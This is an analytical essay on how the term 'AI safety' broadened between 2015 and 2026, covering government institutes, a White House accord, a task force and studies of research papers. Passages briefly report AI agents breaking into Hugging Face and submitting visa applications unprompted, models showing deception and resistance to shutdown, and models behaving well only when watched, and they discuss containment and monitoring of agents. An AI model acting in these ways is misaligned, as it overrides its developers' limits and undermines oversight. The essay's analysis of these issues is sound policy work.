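Some of the research on society continued. In December 2025 the institute found that nearly a tenth of people in Britain used chatbots and similar systems for emotional purposes every week. That month *Science* published a study by the institute's researchers and others, which found that further training could make language models up to 51% more persuasive on political questions but also less accurate. Persuasion fits under security fairly easily, because a hostile government might use such a model, but the emotional use of chatbots doesn't.

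The 2025 announcement ended the institute's focus on testing for bias. In early 2024 the institute had reported that image generators still produced racially biased pictures, but such tests had been a small part of its work. Its first detailed results on language models, published in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomous agents and safeguards. Kyle's claim was therefore mostly right. This comparison is limited to published work, however, and the institute may do much more work on crime than it publishes.

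Since July 2026 the institute has belonged to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its American counterpart has had more difficulty. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and has no permanent leader. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. It still publishes other work, and on 24 November its parent body, NIST, released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) as a draft for public comment.

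Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics worried that politicians might alter or suppress its findings. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, cites the administration's explanation that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions. The two institutes began with the same name and now differ mostly in money and independence, which don't depend much on what a government calls them.

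Secrecy is a more plausible effect of treating AI as a security matter. The Associated Press compares the centre with the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public, so that manufacturers learn from one another's failures and buyers can choose a safer car. A security agency often has good reason to withhold such data, because a report on how a model helped with a cyberattack may also teach attackers. If governments keep every failure secret, researchers outside government will learn less from the failures that could safely be published. The Associated Press report does not connect the centre's silence with its name, so this remains a worry about the future.

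### Failures with no attacker

The main objection to the change is that AI can do great harm without anyone intending it. The Center for AI Policy compared focusing on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane is safe. It argued that people will hand more decisions to AI systems as these improve, and that a malfunction in an electricity grid, a water system or a financial market could be devastating. It added that models had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down.

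The centre took no side in the debate about bias and was prepared to give it up. It thought the American institute's name hardly worth arguing over, but it wanted the institute to keep working on both misuse and "technical risks inherent in the AI systems". It objected to a narrow remit, so someone who likes the word "security" can still agree with the centre.

A defender of the security view can also argue that loss of control is a security problem. Companies already guard against employees who use their legitimate access to harm the company. An AI agent that gets around its restrictions poses much the same problem, and companies can counter both by limiting access, recording what each user does and investigating anything unusual. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff detected the intrusion before anyone knew that no human had ordered it.

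Security methods work for containing an agent, but are less useful for explaining why it misbehaved. The reason may lie in how the developer rewarded it during training, and a better firewall does not change what a model has learned to pursue. A company that treats each escape as a security breach will keep improving its defenses rather than examining the training. Models also differ from dishonest employees, who usually know what their employer would forbid. A model may do damage by following exactly an objective that its designers specified wrongly.

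Other failures involve no intruder or rogue agent. A diagnostic program may miss cancers in patients unlike those in its training data, and the chatbots in the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides had no attacker to defend against. Supporters of a narrow security body can answer that medical regulators, equality commissions and courts exist for these cases, and in Britain many of them do. That is a fair answer where a regulator has the staff to test an AI system. It is harder to defend for general-purpose models, because the same model may give medical advice, write software and talk to a lonely teenager, and each regulator sees only one of these uses.

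### The White House accord

By the summer of 2026 the American government had begun to take up loss of control, but its first step still concerned security. On 2 June Trump signed an order on AI "innovation and security" that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this as coming full circle, though Biden's order had been mandatory. In the part of the order reproduced by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the section on releasing such models is titled "Secure Frontier Model Deployment" and gives tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the agency that defends civilian networks.

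The Hugging Face attack and several similar incidents followed. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the four layers each company promises: internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

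Under the accord, reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies must monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) linked this clause to the recent incidents. The companies also agreed to meet to "improve the safety of their systems". The administration had earlier removed "safety" from the name of its testing centre, but the accord it signed uses both "safety" and "alignment".

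The accord only partly deals with loss of control. A model that breaks into a hospital's computers without instructions would clearly violate it. A model that deceived its developers, or behaved well only while they were watching, would be a failure of alignment, but the signatories did not say how to test for this. The outside auditor checks whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Well-run controls can still miss the problem, so David Krueger's complaint about companies that call a model aligned when it only seems aligned to them would apply here. The accord has no rule about when to stop training or withhold a model, and it does not mention extinction. It is also voluntary, and the signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

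On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The alignment community had used "superintelligence" for the machines it feared most, but in American government documents the term now also covers software as simple as a mail-sorting program. An official who warns about the dangers of superintelligence will now have to explain which kind is meant. Crowell & Moring cites a poll in which 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred the new term.

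### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period of work that ends in February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk, namely cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The first two also appeared in the British announcement of 2025.

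That phrase could refer both to who may use a model and to what a model does on its own. Clayton's public remarks suggest he at least partly means the second. His example was a set of Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website during tests between May and August, though nobody had tried to misuse them. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton says companies are to blame even when their systems act independently. "If your product does that, you are responsible", he said of AI products that hack websites.

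A liability rule can treat an AI agent somewhat like a dangerous dog, whose owner has to pay for a bite whatever the dog intended. Such a rule gives companies a strong reason to prevent harm without requiring the government to understand a model's goals. But it applies only after harm that somebody can identify and repair, such as a mistake on a visa form or a hacked server, so it offers little protection against extinction.

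Clayton wants a system for reporting incidents, and the task force is considering whether to make reporting compulsory. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Officials have also said they expect the industry to do most of the risk management, according to *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* (Hindustan Times), which cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter.

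The Justice Department set up a separate task force on 5 November to deal with misuse. It will pursue foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, and one of its aims is to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (the department, quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). This is closer to a pure security body than the Super Intelligence Force, Clayton's group, which the government created alongside it with a much wider remit. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton's group will also consider civil liberties, the cost of excessive regulation, and risks to finance, farming, transport and the water supply.

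## What drove the widening

AI safety now covers much more than hacking and runaway agents. There are at least six plausible explanations for how it grew. The proposed causes are technology, money, politics and, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, sabotage. The explanations can be partly tested against each other because they lead to different predictions about when each subject was added and who added it.

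### New systems and new harms

The simplest explanation is that AI changed, and Fearnley and Habli attribute the broadening of "safety" mainly to the technology itself. Their example of an older system is a nuclear power station, which is largely closed, has clear boundaries and fails in ways engineers understand fairly well. The people responsible for it could concentrate on a short list of mostly physical harms. Anyone can use a language model to discuss almost anything, the model changes whenever its developer retrains it, and many industries use it at once. It can also do harm in ways no reactor could, for instance by producing a deepfake, and people needed a word for preventing such harms.

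If this is right, a subject should enter AI safety at about the time that systems become able to cause the harm. Some subjects did. OpenAI began to worry about machine-written fake news in 2019, when GPT-2 could write a convincing page of it. Stuart Russell criticized recommendation algorithms in the same year, when billions of people were using them. Teenagers' attachment to chatbots became a safety issue only after chatbots became capable of eliciting it.

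Jobs and autonomous weapons don't fit the explanation that subjects were added in response to harm. Russell and colleagues included both in their research priorities in January 2015, nearly eight years before ChatGPT, when no AI system could do much of an office worker's job. The Stanford study that found falling employment among young people in occupations exposed to AI came out ten years later. The drafters probably saw the technology coming and wanted to be ready for it, but if subjects could be added either before or after the harm, then harm doesn't explain when they were added.

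A second difficulty is that some harms changed label without changing in character, as those on Laura Weidinger's lists did between 2021 and 2023. Language models improved a great deal in those two years, but discrimination remained the same kind of problem. Better technology explains why people had more to worry about, but not why they called these worries safety issues when "AI ethics", "responsible AI" and "trust and safety" were all available.

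Besides technology, Fearnley and Habli list other things that psychologists think make concepts of harm expand, including a growing sensitivity to risk in Western societies and a decline in violence, which may lead people to count milder harms. They suggest that AI's potential effect on so many lives may have made researchers, governments and the public more alert to risk. This is a reasonable guess, but they offer no measurements of it.

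### The search for respectability

David Krueger's explanation is that the alignment community widened the term to make work on extinction risk respectable. That would account for why the widening began around 2015, well before there were products to regulate, and why the first problems added were ones that other computer scientists already took seriously.

The community was under pressure at the time to focus on short-term issues. Ariel Conn, then at the Future of Life Institute, introduces an interview with Dario Amodei in *Transcript* (Conn, 2016) by recalling the four White House symposia on AI held that summer. Conn had watched many hours of talks and noticed how often researchers got up to insist that speakers discuss only short-term issues.

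In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei says he worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" while putting off another project, and that he and Chris Olah wanted to connect AI safety, which people usually discussed in an "abstruse, abstract way", with the machine learning of the day. Another co-author, in the same conversation, calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many people did not take safety seriously, he says, so the aim was to collect problems that researchers would accept as reasonable and to find credible co-authors at several institutions. He talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. He now thinks the paper chose the wrong problems but mattered as a way of building consensus.

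This is better evidence than Krueger's recollection because the speaker is describing his own motives, though he is recalling them years later in a film his company made about itself. His motive also differs slightly from the one Krueger suspects. He says he chose the problems so that people would take safety seriously, but he does not say he wanted the word "safety" to cover more.

The desire for respectability also explains only the first step. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left misuse, bias and jobs out of its scope. Someone who wanted to impress machine-learning researchers in 2016 had a good reason to write about cleaning robots, but not about nerve agents or racist jokes. By late 2023, governments were discussing loss of control at Bletchley Park, so the community had much less need to seem respectable, yet the official list of subjects was at its longest.

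### New funders

In 2020 a few philanthropic donors still paid for much of the field. *Timeline of AI safety* lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave large grants to established organisations, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which was shifting towards grants to individuals. Governments and investors arrived later with much more money and their own interests. Researchers who wanted that money had a reason to describe their work in terms a ministry or an investor would recognise. If money drove the widening, new subjects should appear shortly after new funders do.

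A 2026 dataset on the field's history gives a rough idea of when the money came. It contains 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including individual grants worth about $764 million. Grants for governance, meaning work on policy and institutions, rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. The British institute and its programmes account for about $159 million, close to the $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy. All the government entries add up to about $339 million, or 44% of the total. Governments accounted for none of the recorded events before 2014 and 24% of those from 2024 onwards.

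The compiler warns that the counts include only the events the project collected, which are only some of what happened. The project covered the years after 2023 in far more detail than the early ones and took many of the recent events from official websites, so governments' share would probably have risen even if governments had done no more than before. Some of the government sums are announced budgets, which may not have been fully spent.

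The published governance figures also have no entry for 2019, when Open Philanthropy, one of the field's oldest donors, put $55 million over five years into founding the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. That grant was three times the size of the 2023 total, and it came before ChatGPT and before any government had an AI safety institute. The rise from $0.4 million to $18.4 million was therefore much less smooth than it sounds.

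The order of events is a bigger problem for this explanation. OpenAI was already recruiting experts on biological risk and cyberattack in August 2022, before the British government put £100 million into its taskforce. The dataset has no individual grants for evaluations (tests of what models can do) before 2024. It then has about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025 and most of it from governments. By that time, OpenAI had published its GPT-4 tests and Anthropic had published its capability thresholds. The money made an existing practice much larger, and probably more permanent, because an institute with a staff and a budget is harder to abandon than a chapter in a company report.

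New funders also sometimes supported existing subjects. The British total includes the institute's fund for alignment research, the oldest subject in the field. The dataset names no research category for jobs, discrimination or recommendation algorithms, so it cannot show whether funding helped bring those subjects into AI safety.

This explanation fits investors better. The dataset lists about $268 million of investment in safety start-ups, beginning in 2023, separately from grants because investors expect a return. About four-fifths went to Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera, which sell protection for AI systems. A bank will pay to stop criminals from hijacking its chatbot, but it is much less likely to pay for protection against human extinction, which it could not buy for itself alone. One would therefore expect private money to move the field towards security. But investors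 joined this part of the field late, since Brundage and colleagues had written about AI and cyberattacks in 2018.

### A mandate that governments could defend

Governments may have broadened "AI safety" to win political support. Voters already worry about fraud, deepfakes and jobs, so a minister can more easily defend funding for an office that covers them than for one that works only on stopping future machines from killing everyone. A broader agenda also gives allies more reason to join. A country with no large AI company may see little point in a meeting about superintelligence, but it will have workers whose jobs might disappear. If this explanation is right, the list of subjects should grow when governments hold summits and set up institutes, and it should change when the party in power does.

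The American institute's long mandate looks like a list of this kind. Alondra Nelson told Albergotti that the broader concerns had some bipartisan support, which is consistent with that. Her argument is about which subjects are politically feasible for a government, and it does little to explain what they have in common.

The changes of 2025 are a more useful test of whether technology alone determined the scope of AI safety. Britain dropped bias from its institute's priorities, and Trump's officials removed misinformation and diversity from government guidance. If technology alone had determined the scope, the list should have kept growing, because AI systems were more capable than in 2023 and more people were using them. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had expected something like this. He told Albergotti in March 2024 that the word "safety" was perhaps at "maximum safety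 coverage before we start using other adjectives", and eleven months later the British government chose "security".

This is good evidence that politicians can shorten the list, but weaker evidence that they lengthened it to please voters and allies. Officials seldom admit to choosing a subject because it is popular, and a government that sincerely thought bias and unemployment were dangerous would have produced much the same documents. Britain's 2023 summit also fits this explanation poorly, because the government defined AI safety widely but then limited the programme to the most advanced models.

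Governments also came later than OpenAI, which published its GPT-4 system card, covering a wide range of "safety challenges", almost eight months before the Bletchley summit. The strongest case for government influence is jobs. Finance ministers have to care about employment whatever they think of superintelligence, and official reports made jobs a regular topic after OpenAI had mentioned them.

### One word inside the companies

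A company that sells a chatbot needs rules about what the chatbot may write, a response for journalists when it writes something terrible, and research on what the next version might do. Calling all of this "safety" is convenient. If companies drove the widening, it should have begun when they started selling general-purpose models, and the added subjects should be the ones that customers and reporters complained about.

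Anthropic's founders recall that shortly after they finished GPT-3 at OpenAI, a colleague who had run trust and safety teams at the payments company Stripe asked the others, "Have you guys heard of something called trust and safety?" She thought that a technology like theirs might need it. She now describes this work as an intermediate step between safety research and something more practical, and as a way to build skills for a time when the stakes are higher. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that safety research and trust and safety met inside a company around 2020, before ChatGPT and before any government AI safety institute.

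For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website, published between December 2015 and July 2025, and 30 publications that mention ethics. They reduced words to their basic forms and grouped related ones, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" counted as one concept, then counted how often each of 75 concepts appeared each year. They also used software to cluster phrases by meaning, labelled the clusters themselves, and read through the articles that mentioned ethics or carried a safety tag.

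The table gives some of their counts for the website. The last row, calculated from those counts, shows "safe" and related words as a share of all nine concepts they tabulated.

| Concept | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Policy | 27 | 11 | 20 | 92 | 122 |
| Alignment | 5 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
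| Ethics | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| "Safe" as a share of the nine | 63% | 39% | 33% | 45% | 51% |

Wilfley and colleagues describe a fivefold spike in uses of "safety" in 2023 and 2024. Measured from 2022, their counts rose even more steeply, to six times as many in 2023 and nearly eleven times as many in 2024. But nobody has divided these totals by the number or length of the articles, and a company with a famous new product probably publishes a lot more than it used to. Uses of "risk" and "policy" also rose steeply.

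The last row of the table crudely adjusts for this. By that measure, "safe" rose from a third of the tabulated vocabulary in 2022 to half in 2024, a real increase but far less than elevenfold. The 2024 share was also below the 2019 level. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for technical research, and its name must account for some of that year's mentions. OpenAI was already using the word before 2023, but by that year it had started to use it differently.

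The phrases containing "safety" changed. Early examples, such as "concrete safety problem" and "safety gym environment", came from technical research. By 2023 and 2024, the articles were full of phrases from management and public policy, such as "safety risk" and "safety security committee". OpenAI tagged two news articles "Safety" in 2022 and 13 in 2023. It originally labelled one of these articles, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, "Safety & Alignment" and later shortened the label to "Safety".

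In the study's clusters, reliability, security, governance and transparency overlap heavily in OpenAI's articles for the general public, and safety connects them. The topics in its research publications are further apart. If OpenAI's scientists had merged these subjects because they had found them to be one problem, their papers would probably show the same overlap. The difference suggests that the company merged them mostly in its communication with the public.

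Wilfley and colleagues go further and conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment. They regard this as ethics-washing, in which a company uses moral language to protect its reputation without accepting any real limits. The word counts are not enough to support this conclusion. "Ethics" and its variants appear in only 16 of the 424 articles, and the concept was never mentioned more than seven times in a year, so "safety" had hardly any ethical vocabulary to replace. OpenAI could also have written about unfairness without using the word "ethics", and word counts cannot show a company's motives. The study covers only one company, and Wilfley and colleagues call for a comparison with the rest of the industry.

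There is some evidence of a wider pattern. One person who attended the March 2024 meeting of the White House's advisory committee told Albergotti that the industry increasingly wanted the term to cover more than physical threats. Companies also have a commercial reason to like a broad term. Amodei told Fortune in December 2025 that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and what business customers want, because "businesses value trust and reliability". A customer and a researcher at the AI company can both use the word "safety" without agreeing on what it means. The customer may take it as a promise that the model won't embarrass their firm, while the researcher may take it to be about loss of control.

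Companies had little to gain, though, from adding autonomous weapons to the scope of AI safety, and no company could promise its customers that it would end unemployment. The 2015 priorities covered both subjects before OpenAI existed.

### Other fields and Yudkowsky's charge

The last explanation is that outsiders claimed the term once it brought influence and funding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that a discipline's boundaries affect which researchers the public regards as experts and who gets included in political conversations. They think these effects grow as a discipline acquires its own journals, conferences and funding bodies. In 2023 governments were asking for advice on AI safety and paying for research on it, so a scholar of discrimination who did not count as a safety researcher risked not being consulted or funded.

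If this explanation is right, the claims should start in about 2023, come from outside the alignment community, and concern work that had long gone by another name. Much of that happened. Seth Lazar and Nelson made their case in July 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute followed that September, and the paper on making the future of work a priority for AI safety came out in 2025. None of these writers hid what they were doing, and there is nothing wrong with wanting attention for one's subject.

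Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people who worked on AI bias had been "very scornful of extinction risk from AI". He guessed that this faction was trying to broaden any word used for work against extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". Mike Solana, an investor, called the confusion of terms purposeful and said it helped people who were "very good at navigating bureaucracies". But benefiting from the confusion doesn't show that they caused it.

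Some of the scorn was real, including Emily Bender's. But Bender and Brian Chen both rejected the "AI safety" label, and someone who planned to destroy AI safety by widening it would have claimed the label. The people who did claim it were more conciliatory. Lazar and Nelson wanted safety to include human rights and democracy "too", and Lazar later helped organise a workshop for both camps.

The charge also blames the wrong people, at least for the early stages. OpenAI put bias and hate speech under "safety challenges" four months before Lazar and Nelson's article appeared. Krueger, who shares Yudkowsky's fear of extinction, recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that racial and gender bias were major targets of the first alignment and safety work on language models. He regrets the result because he thinks it later helped the Trump administration and technology interests dismiss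 the whole field as woke. His account implies that people who worked on alignment helped bring bias into AI safety, and some of them had already been calling AI ethics "short-term safety".

Yudkowsky called his charge a guess, and Albergotti's article contains no letter, minutes or admission to support it. A milder version is easier to believe. Fearnley and Habli list several causes of concept creep, including campaigners who stretch a concept to make an issue seem more serious. A researcher on unfair lending might call it a safety problem for that reason, without thinking about extinction at all. The resulting competition could still harm extinction research, and Yudkowsky would be entitled to complain about it.

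Nelson accuses the British government of narrowing the term, while Yudkowsky objects to its being widened. Each treats their own definition as the natural one and the other side's as a tactical move.

### Six subjects compared

A subject could be on the field's agenda for years before anyone in authority listed it under "safety", so the table gives both dates where possible.

| Subject | On the agenda | Listed under "safety" | Who brought it in | Explanation that fits best |
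|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 2022 | 2023 | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Companies |
| Cyberattack | 2015 | 2023 | Russell and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues, then companies | Companies, with investors later |
| Content rules | 2019 | 2023, with a hint in 2019 | OpenAI | New systems and companies |
| Recommendation algorithms | 2019 | Seldom; usually "alignment" | Russell, then Stray and colleagues | New systems |
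| Arms control | 2015 | No clear date | The Future of Life Institute, following humanitarian campaigners | None; respectability fits only the date |
| Jobs | 2015 | 2023 | Russell and colleagues, then OpenAI and the British government | Government mandates, for the second date |

Half of the subjects were already on the agenda in 2015, too early for explanations that depend on products, institutes or large sums of public money. A desire to look like ordinary engineers fits the date, but an open letter about autonomous weapons was an odd way to pursue respectability. Perhaps no special explanation is necessary. The people who met in Puerto Rico included economists and lawyers as well as computer scientists, and they wanted AI to be "beneficial" and listed the ways it might not be.

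Nearly everything in the second column of dates happened in 2023. ChatGPT had just made AI famous, companies were publishing safety documents, governments were planning a summit, and people in other fields had started paying attention. New technology, public money, politics, corporate convenience and outside claims could each explain a burst of widening that year, so the dates do not help to choose among them.

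OpenAI's system card came out in March 2023, Lazar and Nelson's article in July and the Bletchley summit in November. This order suggests that the companies were the first to apply the word "safety" to most of these harms, but it is weak evidence because the gaps are only a few months and the groups were reading each other's work. People also moved between the groups. Amodei helped write the 2016 paper on accidents, the 2018 report on misuse and the announcement about GPT-2, and then ran a company with its own list of thresholds. It is hard to say whether he brought a subject in as a member of the alignment community or as an employer with a product to sell.

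The alignment community seems to have influenced which kinds of misuse came first, while the companies supplied the documents and the budget. Biological weapons are an example. A company worried only about its reputation would have started with racist jokes and bad medical advice, which users were far more likely to encounter. OpenAI did test for problems like these, but Anthropic built its first thresholds around catastrophes. People who already feared extinction had an obvious reason to choose a danger that could kill on a similar scale.

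The history of recommendation algorithms contradicts the last explanation, that outsiders were claiming an influential term. Russell, already one of the best-known researchers on the control of AI, brought the subject in when he looked for a present-day example of a machine with the wrong objective. If outsiders had been responsible, one would expect it to have come from the trust and safety staff or critics of social media who already worked on it.

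## Did the research widen, or only the word?

Counts of papers and co-authors suggest that the AI safety field took in a lot of research on misuse and on attacks against models, but very little on discrimination or jobs. Governments and companies had put most of the new subjects under "safety" by the end of 2023, but researchers did not have to use the same label. A scholar of discrimination could go on calling the work AI ethics, while an engineer who had spent years attacking image classifiers could start attacking chatbots and call that AI safety.

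### Counting papers by one definition

One way to tell new research from relabelled research is to apply the same definition to papers from every year. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) did this for 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences, seven on machine learning or language technology and three on ethics. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI ethics, AI safety, reliability or other. A more detailed pass then removed papers that treated ethics or safety only as a side issue. A model from a different family repeated the work on samples. One author checked the 131 cases where the two models' labels differed and agreed with the original label in 96.

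Silva deliberately used a narrow definition of safety, close to the one in AI companies' own frameworks. It covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. By this definition, the conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. Because the conferences nearly tripled in size, the share of ethics papers stayed between about 5% and 7%.

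Relabelling alone could hardly produce so large a rise, but one of Silva's rules exaggerates it. Silva counts an attack on a language model as safety research, but an attack on an image classifier as reliability research. A researcher who switched from image classifiers to language models as chatbots became popular would appear to have joined the field, perhaps without learning a new method. This problem affects research on understanding models less, because Silva counts general insight into how a model reasons as safety even when it comes from a toy model. That research also grew, from 19 papers to more than 400.

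The mix of subjects also changed. The paper counts in this table follow from Silva's percentages.

| Kind of safety research | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% (about 6) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (about 8) |

Agent foundations is the theory of how an idealised rational agent would reason and act, and it was long MIRI's speciality. The number of papers on it at these conferences hardly changed, but its share fell sharply because hundreds of people arrived to work on other things. The conference papers also leave out much of the discussion, which took place on the alignment community's own forums. MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024.

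The 2026 dataset on the field's history has a similar pattern and a similar weakness. The share of recorded events in foundations and strategy, which combines agent foundations with forecasting and philosophical work on global risks, fell from 67% up to 2013 to 6% from 2024 onwards. But the dataset has only nine events for the early period. Six of those, spread over nine years, were in this category, compared with roughly five in the two and a half years from 2024.

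Its compiler also writes that organizations in the field are dropping the word "safety" from their names. The British and American institutes did drop it. The compiler's other example, Open Philanthropy, became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but its old name never contained the word.

Some research stopped being called AI safety because it succeeded. The dataset's search found 25 preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods from 2021, and 1,777 from 2025. Companies now routinely use these methods to build chatbots, so many of the people who write about them probably don't think of themselves as safety researchers.

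### Misuse and security

Much of the work that grew fastest concerns misuse. Over the six years, Silva counts 422 papers on red-teaming, 127 on resistance to attacks and 124 on safeguards, which together make up almost a third of all the safety papers. Research on how to trick a chatbot into giving forbidden instructions is research on misuse, even if the abstract never mentions people who would misuse it. But the group that rose from 18% to 60% also includes 398 papers on alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour during training, so the field turned towards misuse and security less than that rise suggests.

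Of 2,182 safety papers, Silva found only one mainly about biological risk and 11 on testing models for dangerous abilities. The total rises to 28, or 1.3%, with the papers on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, and on controlling models that may be untrustworthy. Silva finds this surprising because the field's stated justification is the threat of catastrophe.

However, Silva's small count is better evidence of what machine-learning conferences publish than of how much effort goes into testing for biological risk. It leaves out industry reports, journals, preprints and workshops. OpenAI reported its biology tests in system cards, and government institutes publish their own reports. Researchers may also withhold some results that could help an attacker.

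The counts are even less useful for cyberattacks, and can't show how much research on AI-assisted hacking has grown. Silva has no separate category for it, and the other large study of conference papers used a language model instructed to leave out research on protecting systems from traditional cybersecurity threats.

### Discrimination and jobs

Only 246 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 11.3%, mention harm to people in their abstracts, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. Silva did not count general references to "harmful content" or catastrophe. The share of safety papers that mention harm to people was 10.6% in the first three years and 11.3% in the last three, while the field grew much larger. If safety researchers had taken up the problems of AI ethics, more of their papers should mention such harm.

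Silva's definitions partly produce this result. A paper on social bias in chatbots is classified as ethics unless its main concern is the safety of advanced models, so a safety researcher's work on bias would usually not be counted as safety research. Silva acknowledges the problem and adds a test that does not depend on this classification. Across both groups, 254 papers gave substantial attention to race. The model recorded whether each abstract described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, ethics, both or neither.

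Of the 254 papers, three used safety vocabulary and 245 used only ethics vocabulary. Some of those 245 examined side effects of safety work. Several found, for example, that filters for toxic language or hate speech harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers could easily have called this a safety failure, but they presented it as a question of ethics. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

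By this measure, the official widening of "safety" between 2021 and 2023 had almost no effect on how scholars of race described their work. Alondra Nelson and others argued that these harms belonged under safety, and governments classified them that way for a time, but the people studying them mostly kept their older terms.

Silva argues that the field's idea of humanity leaves out Black people, so the field treats harm to them as mere bias and reserves "catastrophe" for threats to everyone else. Silva draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who traced the modern Western concept of the human to the justification of slavery and colonialism. The counts are consistent with this explanation but cannot establish it, because a scholar may send a paper on race to an ethics conference for other reasons. The reviewers there may know the literature, or the scholar may dislike the safety label, as Emily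 Bender does. Silva also worries that people will read the study as a case for absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms".

The data on jobs are thin. The study found 58 papers on labour and the work of preparing data, about 1.4% of the ethics papers, and its categories allowed them to count only as ethics. Most research on employment, including the Stanford payroll study, appears in economics, so a search of computer science conferences would miss it. The official reports that list the labour market among the risks of AI therefore rely largely on work by economists, who have had little reason to call themselves safety researchers.

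### Who writes with whom

Researchers who use different words might still work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure how often safety and ethics researchers collaborate. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about either subject, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

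They sorted these papers by keyword. A paper was purely safety if all its matches came from the safety list (44.6% of papers), purely ethics if they all came from the ethics list (45.9%), and mixed otherwise (9.5%). They classified authors the same way, combining the scores of everything each person had written.

Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of the pairs who had written a paper together were in the same camp. If people had chosen their co-authors without regard to camp, the figure would have been about half, since the two camps are of similar size.

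Roytburg and Miller conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". This contradicts their table, which classifies 27.0% of authors with two or more papers as purely safety, 22.0% as purely ethics and 51.0% as mixed.

Under this definition, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because its keywords would all have to come from both lists at once. Yet almost 17% of the links are between the two groups, and the published percentages match what we would see if every author belonged to one group or the other. The calculation must therefore have assigned people with mixed records to one of the groups, though Roytburg and Miller do not explain how. The 83.1% figure means that people who lean towards one subject mostly write with others who lean the same way.

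Even that weaker result partly follows from the method. Co-authors share at least one paper, and that paper's keywords help determine which camp each of them is placed in. Sorting the same people by whether they write about images or text would probably also put most co-author links within groups rather than between them.

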